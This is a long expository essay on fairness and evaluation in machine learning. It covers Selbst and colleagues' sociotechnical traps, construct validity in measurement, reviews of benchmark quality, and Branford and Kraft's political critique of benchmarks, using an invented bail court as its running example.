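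A tool can also change an institution's goals. Criminal law recognises at least seven reasons for punishment, among them deterrence, retribution and rehabilitation. A risk score used in sentencing is mainly relevant to one, confining dangerous people. A judge who has a score for that purpose but not for the others may give that purpose more weight.

Selbst and colleagues argue that some of these effects follow known patterns. The computer scientist Rob Kling used the term "reinforcement politics" for the way existing groups use a new technology to strengthen their position, as when managers buy software to monitor their staff. The sociologist Steve Barley observed that when CT scanners arrived in two hospitals, radiologists and technicians already in a power struggle fought over who could run the machines and interpret the images. Another pattern is "reactivity", in which people change their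 behaviour because someone is measuring it. The COMPAS questionnaire asked defendants how many of their friends had been arrested. Defendants have an obvious reason to answer dishonestly, and a model built on the assumption of honest answers would then misjudge them. After a local election, the winning government might also use a tool meant to reduce the jail population to keep people in jail instead.

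A designer can use such cases to identify where trouble is likely, but not to predict whether the judges in a particular court will defer to the tool or resist it. The paper therefore recommends working through "what if" scenarios and running pilot studies before full use.

### The solutionism trap

Every remedy so far assumes that someone will build the tool. The solutionism trap is forgetting that the best response to a problem may involve no technology. Developers who start with a model can consider more and more of its social context, and do it well, without ever asking whether the model should exist.

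The paper describes two situations in which widening the view won't help. In the first, people disagree politically about what is fair or keep changing their minds, but a model needs a fixed definition. In the second, the setting is too complex to model or depends on things nobody can measure, so a rough approximation is as likely to do harm as good. The pretrial case has elements of both. Missing a hearing may mostly be a sign of poverty, a city's residents may disagree about what jail is for, and elected judges may respond to changes in public mood.

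The remedy is to treat a decision not to build as a respectable result, as some interface designers already do. A city might release most people charged with non-violent crimes by default, which would remove much of the need to score their risk. A developer may also shelve a tool after trying it, as Amsterdam did with a model for checking welfare applications.

If researchers decline to build a tool, the court goes on relying on human judgments, which Selbst and colleagues say are full of potential for bias. They therefore ask researchers to compare a proposed tool with the existing human process as well as with other algorithms and policies, but benchmarks rarely include the human process.

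### Five questions in reverse order

The paper presents the traps from the narrowest technical mistake to the broadest. For someone planning a project, it suggests going through them in the opposite order:

1. Is a technical solution appropriate here, given the local politics and the alternatives?
2. Will the tool affect its surroundings predictably, so that the problem it solves is still the same problem afterwards?
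3. Can it accommodate an idea of fairness that involves procedure, depends on context and remains open to challenge?
4. Does it reflect the social and technical requirements of the place that will use it?
5. Does the description of the system include the data and the people that matter to fairness in that place?

A researcher may stop at any of these questions. The order makes sense because a "no" to the first makes the later work unnecessary. A team that starts with the last may spend years modelling judges for a tool the court didn't need. Sometimes the law has already settled the first question. Pennsylvania, for instance, required a risk tool for sentencing, so the remaining questions apply to a tool that will be built anyway. Whatever the answers, the paper recommends that researchers publish them as limitations.

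### How wide is wide enough?

Selbst and colleagues accept that no model can contain a whole society and that including everyone and everything would destroy the benefits of abstraction. They propose drawing the model's boundary to include at least one technical element and one social element, such as an institution, a regulation or a human decision.

This is a minimum, and it gives little help in deciding when to stop widening the frame. Adding the judge to the invented court changed the ratio from 2.7 to 4.8. Adding the prosecutors who choose the charges, or the defendants who can't afford bail, might change it again. A critic could accuse almost any study of the framing trap by naming one more thing it left out.

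Ordinary calculation can resolve part of the difficulty. Suppose the developer has no data on the judges but is confident that they detain only flagged people, and between half and all of those in each group. The ratio of wrongful detentions is then between 1.3 and 5.3, and publishing that range would be more honest than publishing 2.7. If the range is too wide to support a decision, the developer knows what to measure next. A reasonable rule is to widen the frame whenever an omitted element could reverse the conclusion. This rule works for judges' detention rates because they are numbers, but it doesn't help in a dispute over what the court is for.

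De Troya and colleagues offer a more systematic method. They divide the sociotechnical frame into an operational part (the people who use the system), an organisational part (the procedures around them) and an institutional part (laws and norms). They call an omission a "misabstraction" if the missing information is critical and its absence causes problems once the system returns to its real setting. The analyst identifies the frame, the missing factor, the resulting mismatch between designers and users, the limitation this creates and its consequences.

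They applied the method to documents in which the Dutch public employment service invited companies to build a system for matching jobseekers with work. The documents covered security and privacy in detail but set no standard for the quality of the matches and did not mention discrimination law. They also gave jobseekers no channel for complaints and did not make clear whether caseworkers could see why the system suggested a match. These omissions make each other worse, because a supplier with no legal requirement in the specification has no duty to test for bias, and a jobseeker who receives worse suggestions has no obvious way to report it.

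The case is useful but limited. Nobody had yet built the system, so the harms are predictions, and the agency may already have a complaints office that the documents didn't mention. The analysts spotted the gaps partly because earlier hiring systems had caused known problems, and spotting them would be harder in a new field. They also leave open how much abstraction is appropriate. The omission they found in the algorithmic frame was the lack of any performance test, overall or by group, so these critics of narrow evaluation were asking for the kind of number a benchmark supplies.

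Galdón-Clavell, of the audit firm Eticas, applied the wide frame to the commercial search platform that Barcelona's public employment agency uses to find candidates for employers. The audit followed about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from 2017 to 2022, through seven stages from the employer's request to the handover of the shortlist. Men and women did equally well overall, but within the middle salary band women reached the shortlist at 79% of the men's rate, just below the American 80% threshold. The pipeline contained nobody aged 55 or over, although that age group made up 15.6% of the city's workforce.

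The salary result is a success for disaggregated evaluation, which doesn't require a sociotechnical frame. The missing older workers are better evidence for the wide view, since testing how the platform treats the candidates in its records could not reveal who was never in them. Their complete absence suggests an eligibility rule or a gap in the records more than a biased ranking. Staff kept no record of the search terms they chose, and the vendor would not disclose how its matching worked, so the audit could not separate the platform's contribution to the disparities from the staff's. It does show that researchers can study a whole institution with numbers, so a wider frame need not mean giving up measurement.

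### The defence of formal work

Even if mathematics can't define fairness and technology may be the wrong response, computer scientists may still have useful work to do. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) accept much of the criticism, including the charge that technical work often treats an unjust status quo as fixed, but they describe four ways formal work can help people who want deeper reform.

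A benchmark can diagnose a problem, as Gender Shades did for face analysis, but a diagnostic measure risks becoming a target. Some employers, for example, now enforce the 80% rule strictly while neglecting other kinds of discrimination.

Formal work can also force people to say what they mean, and this point is Abebe and colleagues' closest answer to the formalism trap. A judge can speak vaguely of "risk", but a programmer has to choose an outcome to predict. Pretrial tools typically predict any missed hearing, while the law concerns defendants who flee or commit violence. Many people miss hearings because they have no transport or are confused about the time. Once the choice is explicit, campaigners can criticise it, as more than a hundred civil rights organisations have done.

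Their other example concerns subsidies for households at risk of financial ruin. In an invented version, one payment could cut either one family's risk from 30% to 5% or another's from 90% to 80%. An official who wants the fewest ruined families should help the family at 30%, where the payment removes 25 percentage points of risk instead of 10, while one who wants to protect whoever is worst off should help the family at 90%. Both goals are defensible, and the official must choose between them before any program can run. Abebe and colleagues add that institutions may still make such choices in private, or choose whatever the cheapest data allow.

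A third use is rebuttal. Computer scientists told the US immigration authorities that no algorithm could reliably predict whether a visa applicant would become a "positively contributing" member of society, and the agency later dropped the plan. Mathematicians can sometimes rule out a whole class of tools, as they did by proving that certain fairness metrics conflict whenever groups have different underlying rates. But when critics object that a tool doesn't work, its makers can respond by improving it. Making police face recognition more accurate would not address the concerns of people who oppose it on principle.

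Lastly, a study of an algorithm can draw attention to an older problem. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* brought readers to an argument about poverty through its account of the software that administers welfare, but there is a risk that those readers will blame the software.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Researchers who work on diagnosis, rebuttal or drawing attention to a problem largely avoid the solutionism trap, because their work doesn't require anyone to install a new decision tool. Formal work can even help answer the first question on the list, by proving that a proposed tool can't do what its sponsors want. This defence is much weaker for a developer who wants to sell a court a model certified as fair, and Abebe and colleagues don't try to defend such a sale.

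### Do researchers avoid the traps?

The five traps now appear well beyond the original paper. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, part of the manual for a software toolkit that computes fairness metrics, explains all five, beginning with solutionism. It also cites Agarwal's "fair wrapper" paper for the definitions of two metrics. Nolan's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems*, on a UNICEF site, condenses the traps into advice for developers.

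Researchers who know about the traps may still fall into them, and no study seems to have tested whether those who cite the paper avoid them more often than those who don't. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) provides the nearest evidence, which is discouraging. It reviewed four years of papers from the field's two main conferences, one of which had published the paper describing the traps. It recorded whether each paper dealt with concrete uses or people's lived experience, and how far it considered marginalised groups. Most papers had commendable goals, but their treatment of harm to those groups was shallow.

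Fahimi, Russo and colleagues (2024), in *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning*, looked for the reasons. In 2022 they interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe who worked on fairness. Several wanted closer contact with social scientists and with the people their systems affect, but found little opportunity for it. One professor sent students to do "short ethnographic studies" at partner organisations. The studies lasted a few days, though ethnography usually takes far longer, and the students had no formal training in it. Another researcher planned to test a system on its intended users but tested it on colleagues instead. A third could not recall a project that had got as far as involving a real end user. In a project with a bank, the researchers could have built separate models to predict default within six months, within a year and so on, but the company's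 budget didn't cover them.

Ten people, most of them connected with a single European project, can't represent a whole field, and interviews capture what people remember about their work. One participant wanted computer scientists to concentrate on accuracy instead of political questions, and to be more independent of socially oriented research. But the obstacles participants described were largely practical, such as short grants, pressure to publish and the need to keep their staff employed, and a list of traps doesn't address these. Fahimi and colleagues suggest that researchers write thorough user studies into their funding proposals, so that the budget and timetable allow for them.

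## The case for better measurement

Some American health-care providers use a model to decide which patients with complicated illnesses should get extra help. They want to choose the patients who most need care, but need is hard to observe. Many developers therefore predict the cost of a patient's care instead, because past bills are in the records. A model can predict costs accurately and still choose the wrong patients. If two people are equally ill but one has had less access to doctors, that person's bills are lower, so the model gives them a lower score for need. When Obermeyer and other researchers examined one of these models, only 18% of the patients it picked were Black, and Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same predicted costs.

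Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use this case to argue that many of the harms people blame on algorithms come from a mismatch between what developers want to measure and what they do measure. On this view, using numbers is fine if someone checks that they measure what their users think they measure. That check can require a broad look at social conditions. Here the link between illness and cost broke down because people had unequal access to doctors, which Selbst and colleagues would call part of the social setting.

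### From a concept to a number

Intelligence, need for care and risk of reoffending are constructs, qualities that people can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can. Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity in the 1950s because they faced this problem with personality tests.

Even a simple measurement rests on assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach start with a person's height, where each reading is the true height plus an error:

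ĥₙ = h + εₙ

Here h is the true height, ĥₙ is the nth reading and εₙ is its error. If the errors are random and centred on zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height. But on dating websites both men and women overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. Averaging thousands of profiles would give a stable figure that is too high, and more so for men.

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives much the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A model that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test results was unreliable. It gave one respected New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The cost of care may be a reliable measurement, but it is not a valid measure of need.

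Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a four-level scheme by the political scientists Adcock and Collier to show how a developer can get from a vague idea to a number. Their main example is chatbot output that demeans social groups, which is part of what developers often call "toxicity".

1. The background concept is everything that people might mean by demeaning text, about any group.
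2. The systematised concept is an explicit definition. The developer might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and list patterns of language that demean them, such as comparing the group to animals, objects or a disease.
3. The measurement instrument is the practical apparatus, including the annotators, their written guidelines and the rule for adding up what they find.
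4. The measurement is the resulting number. Under a simple adding rule, a reply with two comparisons to animals and one to a disease would score 3.

People without technical training can contribute most easily at the second level, because a disability campaigner, for example, can object to a written definition far more easily than to a scoring program. But Wallach and colleagues find that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the first level to the third, so annotators have to work out the definition for themselves, as happened with two popular tests for stereotypes. Benchmarks of mathematical reasoning have a similar weakness. The MATH paper describes its subject as "problem-solving abilities", while the FrontierMath paper refers to AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. Two models with high scores on different benchmarks may therefore be good at different things.

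### Evidence that a test is valid

Researchers can't check a measurement of a construct against known correct answers, so they have to assemble several kinds of evidence that it is valid. Jacobs and Wallach describe seven kinds, and Wallach and colleagues apply them to measuring demeaning text.

Face validity means the test looks reasonable. A colleague might question it after noticing that the list of patterns leaves out slurs. Content validity means the definition covers the important parts of the concept and nothing else, and the test follows the definition. People with disabilities might point out that the definition should also cover calling them "inspirational", which can be demeaning.

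Other evidence comes from comparing scores. A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of an established test of the same concept, and discriminant validity if they do not simply track a different concept, such as hostility. Predictive validity means the scores predict related facts that were not used in the test. Hypothesis validity means they fit what people already know, for example that demeaning text causes complaints. The seventh kind, consequential validity, concerns what happens when people use the scores.

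The health-care model failed two of these checks. It failed discriminant validity because its predictions correlated strongly with race, in the opposite direction from what racial differences in health would suggest. It failed predictive validity because patients with equal predicted costs were not equally healthy. An ordinary test set would not have revealed either problem, because its reference answers would also have been costs.

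Convergent validity has the same problem. COMPAS scores would probably agree with scores from other risk tools that use arrests as a proxy for crimes, but that agreement would only show that the tools rest on the same assumption. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's scheme to language models that grade other models' answers, where a shared bias could mislead in the same way.

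### Can a dataset stand for a general ability?

Raji and colleagues took the title of their paper from a Sesame Street book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum of "everything in the whole wide world". The museum's last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. They argue that a benchmark can't cover all of "visual understanding" or "language understanding", just as the museum can't hold everything, because any dataset is a finite collection that particular people put together for particular reasons.

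Their evidence is how researchers built two famous benchmarks. The makers of GLUE, a set of tests of general language understanding, asked colleagues for ideas and received 30 proposals. They narrowed these down largely for practical reasons, such as licensing problems, awkward formats and too little room for improvement. The final tasks were all in English and did not systematically cover the skills that linguists would list. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a dictionary-like database that other researchers had built for another purpose. About 45% of its pictures came from the United States and roughly 1% each from China and India. A later study found that image searches in Hindi would have produced very different pictures of weddings and spices.

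Companies have nevertheless presented high scores as signs of general ability. In 2021 Microsoft announced that one of its models had beaten the human score on GLUE's successor, and called this a milestone toward general AI. Averaging scores over many tasks is also misleading, because some tasks require higher accuracy than others. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises, but choosing mushrooms to eat requires 99% or more.

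They argue that adding more tasks would not solve the problem, and recommend reserving benchmarks for well-defined practical tasks. To study broader abilities, researchers could write test items systematically, analyse errors, or remove parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes.

The argument depends less on benchmarks being finite than on the lack of a list to sample from. The invented court's 1,000 test cases are finite too, but they can represent the city's defendants because the court can draw them at random from a list, and a statistician can then calculate the margin of error. Nobody has a list of every act of understanding language, so nobody can draw a random sample of those acts or calculate its margin of error. This is a strong objection to claims of general ability, but it doesn't apply to a narrow benchmark with a clear population.

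It also doesn't entirely rule out testing broad abilities. Psychologists infer broad abilities from a limited number of questions, using theories about how abilities relate to one another. Freiesleben and Zezulka think tests of language models could do something similar, but that researchers don't yet have the theory. They also warn against simply giving models tests designed for people.

### From a score to a conclusion

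Whether a benchmark is valid may be the wrong thing to ask, because the same score can support one conclusion and not another. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore treat validity as a property of conclusions. (Some philosophers treat it as a property of the test itself, and Freiesleben and Zezulka consider the two views compatible.) They write the relationship as

M(F) ∧ A → I

The measured scores M of a set of models F, together with some assumptions A, imply a conclusion I. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe five kinds of conclusion, which could apply to the invented bail model as follows.

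| Kind of conclusion | Claim about the bail model | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | It will be right about 76% of new cases of the same kind | The test cases are independent of the model, come from the same population and are numerous |
| Extrapolation | It will do about as well on other courts' records | Performance holds up across related datasets and metrics |
| Conceptualisation | It is good at assessing the risk of flight | The outcome, the data and the metric capture what "risk of flight" means |
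| Predictability | No model could do much better | Developers have tried varied models with enough data, and no important facts are missing |
| Decision | The court should detain the people it flags | The rule reflects the real costs and benefits, is fair across groups and has no harmful side effects |

A conclusion can fail at any row, even if the others hold. In the ImageNet competition, the rankings carried over to other datasets, but the metric was a poor match for the concept of recognising pictures. A program got full marks if the correct label was among its five guesses. Given a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", a program that guessed "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" would get full marks. A program that guessed two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign would get none, even if the photograph showed the dog sitting in a street.

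Freiesleben and Zezulka's other case is closer to that of the court. In 2017 the Fragile Families Challenge invited researchers to predict how children's lives would turn out by age 15, using interviews with more than 4,200 American families. The organisers received 160 models. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a lay-off in the family.

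The variety of models supports the conclusion that lives are unpredictable. But the data had 12,942 variables for only 4,242 families, so the models may have had too few examples to learn from. Other researchers later interviewed 40 of the families and found that the survey had missed things that mattered. One child got better grades than predicted thanks to a strong network of people outside the immediate family, which no survey question covered. A different study predicted the hourly wages of people in their forties much better, with a score of 0.53.

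Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude more narrowly that predictions of individual lives are likely to be poor with the data usually available, especially for young people and marginalised groups. This is still useful to a court, since a bail model makes a similar kind of prediction, often from far fewer facts about each person. The example also shows that a benchmark can help limit exaggerated claims.

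### Six steps from understanding to accuracy

Hutchinson and colleagues compare asking whether a model is good to asking whether a glass is good, which depends on whether the glass is for a toddler or for serving wine to the boss. They distinguish learner-centric evaluation, which compares learning methods, from application-centric evaluation, which examines what a model will do among the people and machines around it.

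Their survey of 200 papers from 2017 to 2021 shows that researchers mostly did the first kind. It covered 100 papers on language and 100 on computer vision, including 25 on medical images. Of the 195 that evaluated a model:

- 76 (39%) used accuracy or a similar metric
- 175 (90%) used test data drawn from the same source as the training data, while 53 used data from a different source (some did both)
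- 31 (16%) reported whether differences were statistically significant
- 26 (13%) gave error bars or another measure of variation

None of the 73 papers from CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, reported statistical significance. The sample is small and predates today's chatbots. The evaluation practices in the sample are also partly reasonable, since accuracy on data similar to the training data is a sensible test of whether a method has learned a general pattern.

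Hutchinson and colleagues write out a chain of approximations to show what a company or a court would assume if it adopted these habits. Each row of the table replaces the one above it with something simpler. X stands for the facts the model receives, Y for the correct answers and Ŷ for the model's answers. "Ecosystem" means the model's surroundings, and "utility" means how much good or harm results.

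| What the evaluator examines | Assumption behind the step | What the court would overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Understand(Model + Ecosystem) | None: this is the goal | Nothing |
| Utility(Model + Ecosystem) | Only direct consequences matter | Whether the developer obtained the records properly, and defendants' rights |
| Utility(Ŷ, X, Y) | Context reduces to inputs and correct answers | Judges, and changes in police behaviour |
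| Utility(Ŷ, Y) | Inputs no longer matter after the prediction | Which defendants the errors affect |
| E{Utility(ŷ, y)} | Numbers can express every effect, and an average can combine them | Harms that have no common scale |
| P(ŷ = y) | All failures are equally bad | The difference between needless detention and a missed hearing |
| P(ŷ′ = y′) | The test data match real use | Changes in who comes before the court |

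E stands for an average and P for a probability. The small letters refer to single cases. The last row is accuracy on a sample, and its marks show that the cases come from the test set.

If all failures are treated as equally bad, which is the fifth assumption, a more harmful model can score higher. The invented court's model wrongly flags 120 people and fails to flag 120 who miss court, so its accuracy is 76%. Suppose a second model wrongly flags 60 and fails to flag 200, which gives it an accuracy of 74%. If a needless detention is three times as bad as a missed hearing, the first model causes 3 × 120 + 120 = 480 units of harm and the second causes 3 × 60 + 200 = 380, so the second is the better choice despite its lower accuracy.

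That calculation still relies on the fourth assumption, because it puts detention and missed hearings on one scale. Hutchinson and colleagues object to this practice and cite a fairness paper that measures the harm of detention "in units of crime prevented". A defendant who loses a job or the care of a child may not accept that this loss can be weighed against missed hearings on a single scale.

More careful evaluations drop some of the assumptions. A developer who compares false positive rates between groups no longer ignores the inputs or treats all errors alike, but still makes the other four assumptions. Adding the judges' detention rates, as in the example of the framing trap, restores part of the context. Testing a model on unusual data drops only the last assumption.

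Hutchinson and colleagues call their notation "pseudo-formal", and it doesn't show how much is lost at each step. For a program that reads handwritten digits on envelopes, most of the losses may be trivial, since one misread digit is much like another and the envelope's owner has little at stake. The chain is therefore most useful as a checklist. Hutchinson and colleagues advise evaluators to document the assumptions they can't avoid, report different kinds of error separately unless they can defend a weighting, and supplement the numbers with comments from people the model affects. They also recommend planning tests around ways a system could fail in use, as software engineers do.

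### What later reviews found

If the field had taken this advice, later benchmarks for language models should have been better. Bean and colleagues checked this most directly. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with a language model left 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

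Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned a contested concept, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 43% reused material from earlier benchmarks, and 12.3% used only easily available data. Such choices can distort results. For example, mathematics exams that ban calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark copied from one doesn't test how well a model handles awkward numbers. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that their benchmark was valid.

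The share that used statistical checks, 16%, matches the share that reported significance in Hutchinson and colleagues' older survey. The samples differ too much for a strict comparison, but they show no sign of improvement.

Bean and colleagues' percentages are also measurements of constructs, and they are not very precise. Usually one expert judged each paper. When two experts judged the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference.

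Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, and try them out on GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems written in words.

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Clear definition, but no separate scores for reading and reasoning |
| Measure only that phenomenon | Slips in arithmetic can hide sound reasoning |
| Use representative questions | Varied questions, but no reworded versions |
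| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Not a problem, as the questions were new |
| Prepare for contamination (test questions in the training data) | No secret questions, and models did markedly worse on new problems of the same kind |
| Compare models statistically | Large sample, with repeated runs |
| Analyse errors | No analysis |
| Justify the test's validity | Comparison with other problem sets, but no account of how school problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

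The review concludes that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but that its users need to be clearer when they draw conclusions about logical reasoning. The checklist is practical, but the review did not test whether benchmarks that follow it lead to better decisions.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's research centre, covers about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 whose main subject was the shortcomings of benchmarks. More than half have appeared since 2023. The review sorts their criticisms into nine groups, including poor documentation, weak construct validity, cheating, commercial pressure and tests that quickly become too easy for models.

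A program that appeared to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays was actually detecting the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. In 2023, GPT-4 could regularly solve easy problems from a programming website if they dated from before 5 September 2021, but it could solve none of the later ones, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. Of 24 leading language-model benchmarks checked, only four came with the scripts needed to repeat their results.

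Eriksson and colleagues started from well-known critical papers and followed their citations, so the review can show what kinds of failure occur but not how common they are. They judge benchmarks unfit to be regulators' main evidence that a system is safe, and call for standard ways of assessing whether a benchmark can be trusted. Their conclusion matters because the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks, for instance in deciding which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk".

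Several of the nine groups of problems would remain even with better definitions. For example, a company that profits from a high score has a reason to rig even a valid test, and a regulator who reads only the score won't notice.

### Can validity include social consequences?

The psychologist Samuel Messick argued that the effects of using a test are part of its validity. Jacobs and Wallach adopt this idea and give the example of a kitchen designer who bases the height of a worktop on the owner's standing height. Even an exact measurement is no help if the owner uses a wheelchair. The model that rated teachers had wider effects. Schools manipulated their scores, teachers taught to the test, and some lost their jobs over scores that conflicted with other evidence. Jacobs and Wallach say nobody should use a measurement in a setting where it would compromise values that people want to uphold.

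On this broad definition, validity covers much of what Selbst and colleagues found missing from fairness research, including the ripple effects of a new tool. But a bail model might predict missed hearings correctly even though jailing people for those predictions is unjust. Calling that model "invalid" would blur two problems with different remedies, since better data could fix a wrong prediction but not an unjust policy. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat whether a score is interpreted soundly and whether to act on it as separate questions. They still want evaluators to examine both, which seems a clearer way to account for consequences than the broad definition.

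Some matters are hard to measure under either definition. Like Selbst and colleagues, Jacobs and Wallach treat fairness as open to dispute. They cite the philosopher Richard Arneson's four understandings of equal opportunity and estimate that formulas comparing groups could capture at most one or two. People arguing about which formula to use are therefore often arguing about values, and putting the argument in mathematical form hides it from those with the most at stake.

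The remaining disagreement with Selbst and colleagues is about timing. Wallach and colleagues want a written definition before anyone builds a test, so that outsiders can challenge it. Selbst and colleagues worry that once a definition is in use, it will prevent such challenges. A court could reduce that risk by setting a date to review the definition, but someone would still have to decide whose objections should change it, and validity theory has no rule for that. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that even how much validity is enough has no definitive answer, although they think higher stakes require stronger evidence.

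## The political critique of benchmarks

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Jason Branford and Angelie Kraft argue that benchmarks distribute power as well as measure performance, because someone has to choose which tests a field uses, and companies that do well on them gain customers, citations and investment. Better measurement would not answer this criticism, because even a perfectly valid test of English would reward work on English over work on other languages.

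### Four forms of oppression

For the philosopher Iris Marion Young, oppression occurs when ordinary social arrangements routinely limit some groups' chances to develop and use their abilities, even without a tyrant. Branford and Kraft leave out one of her five forms of oppression, violence, which they think benchmarks promote only indirectly.

Exploitation is a steady transfer of benefits from the people who do the work to someone else. Annotators who write and label test questions, often for low and unstable pay, are the obvious case. Branford and Kraft extend the idea to researchers. When a university team raises the score on a popular benchmark, it publishes its method, and any company may use it. But only companies with enough computers and customers can turn the method into a widely used product, so the field's shared work mostly benefits companies that already have both.

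Marginalisation means shutting people out of useful participation. A laboratory that can't afford to train a large model never appears near the top of a leaderboard. A researcher who works on a language with little online text may make advances, but few people notice because most popular benchmarks test English. The better-known multilingual tests are often translations of English ones.

People are powerless, in Young's sense, if they take part in something but have no say over its terms. Young had in mind workers who follow orders, as opposed to professionals, and AI researchers are professionals. Branford and Kraft reply that researchers whose careers depend on other people's benchmarks are like athletes who have no influence over the rules of their sport. They also count the public as powerless. A court official who picks a model from a leaderboard, for example, has no practical way to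 check or challenge the score.

Cultural imperialism occurs when a dominant group's outlook passes for common sense and other outlooks seem partial or strange. Developers contribute to it if they present a benchmark as a test of facts about the world when most of its questions are about the West.

The word "oppression" fits some of these groups better than others. An annotator on insecure pay is close to Young's own examples. A salaried researcher who has to report a score on an unwelcome test has a much milder grievance, even if both have the same source.

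### Who supplies the tests

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured how much the field depends on datasets from a few institutions. They used Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine-learning papers and datasets, and credited each dataset to the institution of the last author on the paper that introduced it. Their sample had 43,140 uses of 1,933 datasets, where a paper that uses three datasets counts three times. Datasets from twelve institutions, most of them Western, accounted for more than half of all uses.

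They also measured concentration within each research area, such as face recognition or translation, with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

G = n/(n − 1) × Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here n is the number of datasets, xᵢ is the number of times researchers used dataset i, x̄ is the average number of uses, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of datasets. G is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. In an invented research area with four datasets, used 70, 10, 10 and 10 times, G is 4/3 × 360/800 = 0.60. That was also the median for real research areas in 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each area, Koch and colleagues estimated that G rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, although the trend was weaker in research on language. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*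 (2022) found a similar imbalance in language research, where as many papers used the top 10% of datasets as used all the rest.

Koch and colleagues suggest that the twelve institutions can shape the field's research agenda and values, but concentration doesn't prove this, and they say that evidence for it is beyond the scope of their study. Their closest example is face recognition, where companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the only funders of four of the eight leading datasets. Those four made up about a third of dataset use in that area. The makers of one of them withdrew it after a controversy over privacy.

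The figures also predate today's chatbots. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the 231 benchmarks that eleven leading developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the people who wrote these benchmarks, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% in universities. The gap was wider for benchmarks published in 2025, at 49.3% to 33.0%, and industry's share reached 64.5% among those that Western developers highlighted.

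However, the same data complicate the picture of a field that must obey a few shared standards. Only one developer used 63.2% of the benchmarks, and 38.5% appeared in a single announcement. Baack and colleagues conclude that companies now use benchmarks less as common measuring tools than as material for a story about progress. A small laboratory in 2019 might have complained that it had to compete on someone else's test. Its successor could complain that each large company picks the tests that suit its own model, which makes comparison difficult for everyone else. (Announcements are advertising, and companies may publish fuller results in technical documents, which the study left out.)

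According to *The Benchmark Trap*, OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the organisation Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. The two kept the arrangement secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model at the end of 2024 and used its FrontierMath result as a selling point. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train the model on the problems. Branford and Kraft write that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". That is too strong, since paying for a test isn't cheating on it, and they offer no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But readers of the announcement didn't know they had a reason to ask whether it had.

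Their other example is an admission by Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, that the company's team had "fudged" the results for Llama 4 "a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks.

### What counts as progress

Power over research could also show in what researchers consider worth doing. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, read 100 of the most-cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. They went through each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and recorded every quality its writers treated as desirable.

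"The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" identified 59 values in 100 highly cited machine-learning papers. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89% and efficiency in 84%. None mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. Only 15% explained, even partly, how the work would meet a need in society, and only one paper discussed possible harms.

Birhane and colleagues argue that technical-sounding values such as efficiency can favour the powerful, depending on how researchers interpret them. Only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency valued needing few resources, the kind of efficiency that could let a poorer laboratory afford to run a model. More often, efficiency meant that researchers could train a larger model on the same computers, which mainly helps researchers who have many computers. Company involvement in the papers they studied grew sharply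 over the same decade.

| Share of the influential papers | 2008–09 | 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one author from a company | 24% | 55% |
| At least one author from a large technology company | 13% | 47% |
| Any tie to a company, including funding | 45% | 79% |
| Any tie to a large technology company, including funding | 21% | 66% |

Birhane and colleagues describe company funding and these values only as consistent with each other, and their study does not show that the funding gave researchers the values. A paper's silence about society is also hard to interpret, because conference papers are short and their readers want to know whether the method works. One of the two conferences has since required papers to discuss their broader impact. Judging which values a paper contained was also partly subjective. Pairs of readers agreed only moderately about individual papers, although they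 largely agreed about which values were most common overall.

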